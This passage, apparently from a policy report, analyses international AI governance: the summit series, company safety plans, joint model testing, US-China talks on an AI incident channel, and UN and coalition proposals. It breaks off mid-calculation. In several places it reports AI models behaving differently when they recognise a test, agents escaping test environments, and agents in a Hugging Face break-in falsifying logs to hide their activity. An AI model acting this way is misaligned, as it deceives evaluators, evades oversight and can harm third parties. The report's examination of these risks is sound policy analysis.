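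The declaration gained more endorsements after the summit closed. It had 88 when India released it on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest official list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly a quarter did not endorse the declaration. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which had signed in Paris, are not on the list.

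Companies and governments also made separate voluntary commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes a commitment to develop tests for languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. These tests are mainly meant to make AI more useful, but they could also help with safety, since a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Tamil.

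| Date and host | Theme | Signatories of the main text | Notable absentees | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023, United Kingdom | Safety | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia | Warning of catastrophic harm |
| 21–22 May 2024, South Korea with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries (ministers) | China, from the leaders' text | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
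| 10–11 February 2025, France | Action | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| 16–20 February 2026, India | Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa | Voluntary projects on access, skills and growth |

### Why the subject widened

This is partly because of how countries become hosts. A summit costs millions, so governments volunteer when they expect something in return. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* observes that each meeting so far has reflected its host's character. Britain wanted a leading role in AI safety, France wanted investors, and India wanted to speak for countries that mostly use AI developed elsewhere.

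In the Swiss papers, officials are unusually frank about such motives. They hoped a summit would present Switzerland as a centre of innovation and encourage small companies to adopt AI. They also wanted to protect Geneva's position, because the UN's headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and Gulf states were courting international organisations. They discussed discrimination, unequal access to computing power and the need to control AI's risks, but as one group of aims among several. Sponsors who pay 250,000 francs or more can get a prominent stand, VIP access and a place on panels in the side programme, though the government says they will have no influence on the official agenda.

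Developing countries had good reasons to want the summits to discuss something other than the risks of frontier models. According to the Swiss papers, few of their representatives attended the first three summits, with India the main exception. In Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that control of AI was "in the hands of a few" and could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. A government with no frontier developer has no one at home to apply a risk threshold to, but it can use cheap computing power, trained staff and models that work in its languages. As the number of guests grew, requests for this kind of help came to outnumber those about frontier models.

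American politics had less to do with the summits' move away from safety than Vance's speech suggests. By the time Trump took office, three weeks before the Paris summit, France had already settled the theme and most of the programme, and had made safety a minor part of the agenda. The new administration can explain why the United States didn't sign in Paris, and probably why the New Delhi declaration avoids any mention of governance.

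There were good reasons to widen the subject. Unequal access to AI is a real problem, and most participants might have stopped coming to meetings about dangers that only two countries' companies could create. But discussing access at a two-day summit leaves less time for safety. Governments can discuss access in many other places, while few other meetings brought the heads of frontier developers together with the governments that have to live with the consequences.

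### Are the declarations worth having?

Defenders can point out that the summits brought AI to presidents and prime ministers for the first time. Bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO had worked on AI for years, but not at that level, according to the Swiss papers. Voluntary texts are also quick to produce, and journalists and legislators can compare a public promise with what a company or government does afterwards. The United States and China have twice endorsed a common text, in 2023 and 2026, which they seldom do on other questions about advanced technology.

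Critics point mainly to how the summit texts changed. Twenty-eight countries signed an earlier warning about catastrophe, while more than three times as many endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't contain the word "risk". Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all endorsed it, which suggests that it required nothing difficult of any of them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found that the week brought strong investment but few binding commitments, and reported mixed feelings among people who had hoped middle powers would gain more influence over AI.

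Summit commitments are harder to follow up because the host changes each time. Each host chooses its own theme, and no permanent body reminds it what the previous host promised. Ministers agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds, but the later hosts, France and India, had no duty to put the result on their agendas, and neither summit's declaration mentions it.

The critics are right about the recent declarations, but their argument applies less well to Bletchley Park and Seoul. Those summits produced useful agreements when a small group of governments that could test models and companies that had them met alongside the larger group. The number of signatures is a poor measure of what a summit achieved, because a host can gain signatures by removing whatever any government might object to.

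### Geneva in 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The UAE will host the sixth in 2028. The theme in Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs.

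Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers. The meeting will be back to back with AI for Good, a large annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Much of the work should happen beforehand, in about five working groups that can prepare declarations or agreements. In a draft budget from December 2025, officials allowed 85,000 francs for these groups' meetings and 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks at the summit. The budget doesn't include the time of the civil servants who do most of the preparation. The officials declined to fix the topics that early, because AI was changing so fast that their choices might be out of date within months.

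Some Swiss legislators want the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to be more ambitious. On 2 October 2026 (Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*), members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, called on the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They asked for results that others can verify instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal.

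The government now recommends that parliament accept the legislators' motion, according to the Green politician Gerhard Andrey (2026) in *Parldigi direkt*. Andrey helped to start the initiative and fears a summit that ends with only a group photo. He wants an international framework for dealing with extreme AI risks, like those for nuclear energy and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent laboratories to test AI models, since developers now do most of the testing themselves. One precedent he has in mind is Basel, where central banks and regulators have negotiated rules for large banks for more than fifty years.

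The Basel banking standards aren't legally binding either, but they work fairly well because they contain numbers, such as how much capital a bank should hold against its loans, and anyone can look up whether a country has put them into its own law. The Geneva working groups could try something similar for AI, such as a shared way to measure how much a model helps a novice attack a computer network. The United States might sign that more readily than a text on governance, since its own agencies already run such tests, though it would be less willing to publish them.

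## Did the summits change what companies and governments do?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety plans before governments met again in Paris the following February. Governments had also commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks and agreed to coordinate their testing institutes. Governments and companies did most of this, though some companies never published a plan. It is harder to tell how much they would have done without the summits.

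### Which companies published a plan

Around the time of the Paris summit, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included plans from 11 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose plan was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. The other seven had published nothing.

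Nvidia added a plan later in 2025, which left six companies without one in a later copy of METR's list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, so by its count eight of the 20 signatories broke their promise, including all three Chinese ones. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published plan in the summer of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Mistral may have an unpublished plan, because it signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies send their plans to the AI Office.

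### What the plans contain

The signatories had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep it below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published plans. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Eight give conditions for halting a model's development and nine for halting its release, but only six companies' plans do both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's does neither. At the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories therefore had a plan with conditions for halting both development and release, and METR did not record how strict those conditions were.

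In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the strictness of 12 company safety plans more closely. They scored each plan on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 plans on each criterion. The researchers work for SaferAI, the group that had urged the European Commission to use its powers early.

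| Part of the plan | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and checking who is responsible | 20% | 75% |
| Whole plan | 18% | 54% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and many said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audits.

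The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do. But the 54% seems realistic, because every practice behind it was already in use at one or more AI companies. The gap is widest for oversight, where a company could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science.

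Evidence on whether companies follow their plans is weaker. Meta's rating rose from unclear in November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to substantially implemented in the institute's July 2026 index, while xAI's fell from substantially implemented to in progress. The ratings depend partly on companies' own survey answers. Meta answered the survey in 2026 and xAI didn't, so the changes may reflect who responded as much as any change in safety.

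### Weaker promises to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its plan, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. Some of the companies made pausing depend on what competitors do.

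The Seoul commitments contain no such exception. A company can defend the exception with the logic of a race to the bottom, in which a competitor builds the model anyway if the company stops alone. That may be true, but a promise that holds only while everyone else keeps theirs is of little use in a race.

Stelling and colleagues found a related problem in plans that measure risk against what competitors already offer. Suppose each company's plan allows it to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After five releases at that limit, the accepted risk is 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times the original level, even though every company has followed its plan.

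Companies have also been slow to report on particular models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report on it some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. The delay did go against the purpose of those commitments, but a breach is hard to prove from the text because Google had called the first release experimental and the commitments set no deadline for such reports.

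### From promise to law

Parts of the commitments reappear in the EU's code of practice and in California's SB 53. METR compares passages from both with the companies' plans.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The company sets and explains them | They must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one | The company describes them in its plan |
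| Who sees the plan | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| A model too risky for its safeguards | The company won't develop or release it | The company says in advance what it will do, and officials can challenge this | The company must follow its own plan |
| Serious incidents | No clause | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of turnover for breaking the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

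The duty to report incidents is the clearest addition. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that no written policy required it to notify any outside body, but California's reporting deadline applies to the company regardless.

The law also shares a weakness with the commitments. California can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote that it "may consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, so the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague. The EU partly addresses this by requiring measurable thresholds.

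The summits deserve some of the credit for these laws, but the idea of a safety plan came earlier. METR proposed such plans in 2023, and Anthropic published one before the first summit. EU negotiators had settled the AI Act's main duties five months before the Seoul summit, so Seoul could affect only the details, and it probably did. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that the code's drafters, who began work a few months after Seoul, built on the commitments. The drafters could ask for a safety plan knowing that most leading Western developers had already publicly agreed to write one.

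Laws now seem to influence companies' plans, rather than the other way around. The Future of Life Institute noticed that five American developers had published fuller plans as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

### The network of testing institutes

Governments promised in Seoul to coordinate their AI safety institutes' research, and in November 2024 they set up a network of the institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

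Members have run three joint tests, more to learn how to test than to find out how safe a particular model was, because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently. In the second test, they examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

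The third and largest joint testing exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it in *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages. Other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked their judgments.

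The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, and the better of the two reached at most 57% in any language. Models had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed. The two judging models disagreed with people in 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient. An institute that relied on such a judge could seriously overstate a model's safety. If a judge wrongly passes a quarter of the unsafe attempts, a true score of 40% becomes 55% (40 + 0.25 × 60).

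Britain led the other half, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on the same tasks and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped. The models had run into faults in the test computers in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so these faults, rather than a lack of skill, may have caused some of the failures. Governments need to know about such errors before they decide a model is harmless because it failed a hacking test.

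All the members except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to a press release from Britain's DSIT, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since it had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

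The work also became narrower. Members agreed on principles such as stating a test's purpose, publishing the method and reporting the uncertainty of the result, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They didn't agree on how much to publish when a method could help an attacker. Their first joint guidance followed in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is mainly for outside testing companies. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

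Membership in the network gives an institute no power over developers. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but that power comes from the AI Act. The American and British institutes depend on agreements with companies, and when the British institute lost access to a new Anthropic model in September 2026, it had no treaty or network rule to appeal to. The network also withheld the names of the models in its third test, so customers couldn't avoid the worse one. Anonymity is a reasonable concession for cooperation on methods, but it puts little pressure on the companies.

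### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and a panel of government nominees comment on a full draft. The writers decide which comments to accept. Governments can't veto the text, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. The lack of a veto keeps the report frank and fairly quick to produce, but it also lets a government ignore conclusions it never endorsed.

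More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominated panel members for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States, which had backed the first edition, did not nominate anyone. The 2026 report is also narrower than the first, covering risks from the most capable models and leaving out bias, privacy and copyright.

The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that safeguards were improving but still had serious gaps, and advised using several at once because any one of them may fail. It judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. But it also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised a test and behaved differently in it. The report used evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover Mythos or the escapes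 from test environments in July 2026. It makes no policy recommendations. A shorter update in November 2025 reported that the number of companies with safety plans had more than doubled that year but that nobody could be sure the plans worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

There is little sign that governments acted on the International AI Safety Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and an official Australian page presents the report and names the country's panel member. The report is about risk, but less than three weeks after its publication, India, Britain, China and other countries whose nominees had advised on it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't contain the word "risk". The report may still have influenced officials who drafted rules at home, but that kind of influence rarely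 leaves evidence.

### Proposals to reform the summits

Velasco and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, wanted to make the summits less dependent on each host. They made six recommendations in January 2025:

- hold a summit every year, with technical and ministerial meetings in between to check on earlier promises;
- keep a small permanent staff, to which each host adds its own;
- split the summit into one track on the most capable AI, for a core group of countries with leading companies as members or observers, and another on AI's public benefits, open to many more countries;
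- let the core group choose hosts two years ahead from competing bids, rotating between regions where possible;
- have the core group set the agenda for its own track, while the host sets the other;
- meet regularly with the UN and the institutes' network.

Governments have moved a little way towards this by naming hosts up to 2028 and having the past, present and next hosts consult each other. But the follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), criticises the summits for still relying on informal rules, agendas set by the host and a makeshift secretariat. It repeats the case for two tracks and a permanent staff.

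The most obvious difficulty is who belongs to the core group. Velasco and colleagues suggested 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and India but no country in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya already helps to run the joint tests. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* praises the New Delhi summit for bringing in more kinds of participants. Many of those participants would lose their say over the most capable models, the subject that Velasco and colleagues consider most important. The proposed second track would let them join discussions but not vote on those models.

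Hosts might also object. Governments pay for summits largely because they can choose the theme, and the Oxford group admits that too much structure could deter them. A smaller group would still have the problem of the most reluctant country, because it would include both the United States and China. A permanent staff that kept a public record of promises and whether they were kept would avoid most of these objections and cost little. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI promises to keep such a record before the Geneva summit, but the nonprofit has companies among its partners and can't require anyone to answer its questions.

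### What would have happened without the summits?

Critics regard the summits as mostly ceremony. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the leaked Paris text as vague and without firm commitments. It also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the UN. If so, the United States got only part of what it wanted, because the final text, which it didn't sign, discusses energy.

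Defenders of the early summits say they got results without a treaty or a permanent budget. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with the commitments, the scientific report and new testing institutes, and say they strengthened safety teams inside companies. Some of these authors have an interest in that conclusion, including Bengio and another who worked for Google DeepMind. But the summits did cost little. Britain spent tens of millions of pounds on Bletchley Park, less than a tenth of what its 2026 Budget set aside for testing, cyber defence and related work.

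Nobody can observe what companies and governments would have done without the summits. Comparing companies that signed in Seoul with those that didn't doesn't show the summits' effect, because a company that already meant to publish a plan had less reason to refuse to sign. Signing also didn't guarantee a strong safety framework. Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the same D− to the frameworks of Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't.

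Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plans before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the 12 plans can be due to it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, so the deadline probably mattered. However, California's law has required plans from the largest developers since January 2026. Seoul may therefore have brought these four companies' plans forward by only about 11 months, unless it also influenced the law.

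The Seoul summit's effect is clearest for Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, which probably haven't trained models large enough for that law to cover. But these companies are not at the frontier, so their models pose the least danger, and Cohere's plan scored lowest of all.

The defenders have the better case on the first two summits and the critics on the last two. Without Bletchley Park and Seoul, there would probably be no network that tests models jointly, since no other organisation was building one. A scientific report would probably have appeared anyway, because the UN has since created its own panel, but governments would have waited longer for it. Paris and New Delhi produced nothing comparable that limits what frontier developers do.

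## Can rival governments agree on limits outside the summits?

Most of the world's frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two could limit the technology even if no other country signed it. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides explained how they saw the risks, and China also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a first for the two countries according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI.

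### Two accounts of the same agreements

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, took charge of the dialogue and held a first session that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Having the trade negotiators lead the dialogue gives AI the attention of senior officials, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks.

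The United States and China soon described the results differently. According to the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

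A more important difference appeared after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, doesn't mention military decisions. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

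Both accounts may be accurate, since human control of AI in general could include weapons. But Bessent's version is vague. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule for "major" actions probably wouldn't. A person could also be "involved" by approving a target after looking at a screen for two seconds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

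United Daily News reported in advance that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, so its article doesn't show whether the round took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri, writing in Caixin three days before the planned date, also wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before releasing a system.

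### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers and may decide to strike back. A quick, credible message that it was an accident, with instructions for blocking the agent, could prevent retaliation.

The US government has to know about the escape before it can send the message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's incident reports go to the state, and the federal government was still considering its own reporting requirement in the autumn. China's rules on generative AI don't cover internal use, where an escape from a test would begin.

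The two governments also need a common threshold for sending a warning. Triolo suggests a warning whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower rule for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. If agents broke into foreign systems 1,000 times a year and five of these cases caused serious harm, Triolo's threshold would produce about 19 warnings a week, and staff might stop reading them carefully. Chan's would produce five a year, but some would arrive after the harm had begun, for example after a hospital had lost its network.

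An incident's severity can also be hard to judge at first. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The governments could therefore agree to send a short warning during an incident and a fuller report later.

Each side then needs technical staff who can answer at any hour, and a way to reach the two presidents if an incident affects something like nuclear command systems. The line also fails if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

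Secrecy is another problem. A useful warning would list the agent's network addresses and describe what it is doing, but it wouldn't need to include the model's weights. But if the agent is exploiting an unknown software flaw, a full description would give the other government a weapon. The sender could instead name the affected software and explain how to block the attack.

In serious cases, both governments have a reason to use the channel even without inspectors. Suppose admitting an accident does a government 2 points of harm through embarrassment, while staying silent does it 50 points of harm if the other side traces the incident and treats it as an attack. Reporting is better if the chance of that is above 4%. This reasoning doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, and a government that had ordered one could even use the channel to call it an accident.

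玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a Chinese state-media account, calls for the rules to include deadlines and consequences for failing to report. Those would make the channel more reliable but would be harder to agree on. Even a perfect channel would only reduce the damage from accidents, without limiting what companies build.

### The United Nations

The UN can include countries that have no frontier developer and no say in talks between Washington and Beijing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. Neither can make binding rules. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of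 AI before. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

On 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. They called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these measures into practice.

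Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. With common test methods, a country without its own institute could at least understand and compare other countries' results.

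Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more than this. When asked, she agreed that an AI developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to cut off a model in an emergency. She said the switch had to be a condition of purchase. Barbados could write that into its own contracts, but a developer can easily do without a market of fewer than 300,000 people. It would be harder for a developer to refuse fifty small countries that insisted on the same clause.

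Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the Bridgetown text as a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries develop AI skills and capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the text names no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for meeting the one-year deadline.

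### Coalitions without the two leaders

Smaller groups of governments can ask for more because they don't need everyone's consent. Norway and Finland started one such initiative in September 2026, and President Emmanuel Macron of France started another in November.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| First signatories | Leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with companies and civil society groups |
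| Support by late November | 32 countries and the Commission | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders |
| What developers should do | Adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators | Disclose abilities, limits and known risks, admit independent experts, strengthen internal oversight and be able to shut models down |
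| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation | Develop a common way to evaluate risks, protect whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders |
| New international body | Explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Study a mechanism for cooperating on warnings and incidents |

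Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) only calls on UN members to "explore" creating one, and it doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

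Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a world agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already hold developers responsible by enforcing European AI rules and laws against hacking. That would be faster, but it would do little about a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in either place, so an agreement would still be needed.

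The Paris Call has the advantage that developers signed it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral took part in the video meeting that produced it. Signatories promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public database, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That would let outsiders compare models that companies now test in different ways. But the announcement set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. Bessent joined the meeting, but the United States was not on the first list of signatories.

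dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron later told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the call's principles to get access to markets. If enough large markets imposed this condition together, the promises could become something close to law. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to make AI a main topic when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China.

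The G7 had already brought political leaders and AI companies together at its summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, and the French government presented the November meeting as a continuation of those contacts. The group adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. China isn't a member, which makes it easier for the G7 to agree but also means that its texts don't commit any Chinese developer.

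In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. A country that ratifies the treaty must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each country can choose how to deal with private companies, and the treaty leaves out national defence and allows exemptions for national security. A binding treaty can therefore still set very few limits on how companies train and release frontier models.

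### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower AI development and stricter safety measures, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, wanted development to continue at full speed.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already weakened their promises to pause on their own, so their leaders had a good reason to ask for a limit on everyone. They may also have had a selfish reason, since a general slowdown could protect companies already ahead.

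Governments responded to the warnings but didn't set a slower pace. Norway and Finland cited them in their call for testing and oversight. Trump responded with the voluntary White House Accord. In November he said both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their "substantial lead" because they were the country's shield against foreign AI.

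### Why a limit on development is harder

Trump also said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". To see how this belief works against an agreement, suppose that each government values winning the race at 100 and losing it at −100, and that an agreement to slow down is worth 20 to both. A government that thinks it has a 70% chance of winning expects

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40

from racing, and refuses. Its rival, with a 30% chance, expects −40 and would gladly sign. The American lead is therefore an obstacle in itself. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, adds that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments put their own chances at 70%, both refuse, although they can't both be right.

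A shared danger changes the result. Suppose racing also carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 200, whoever is ahead. The leader now expects

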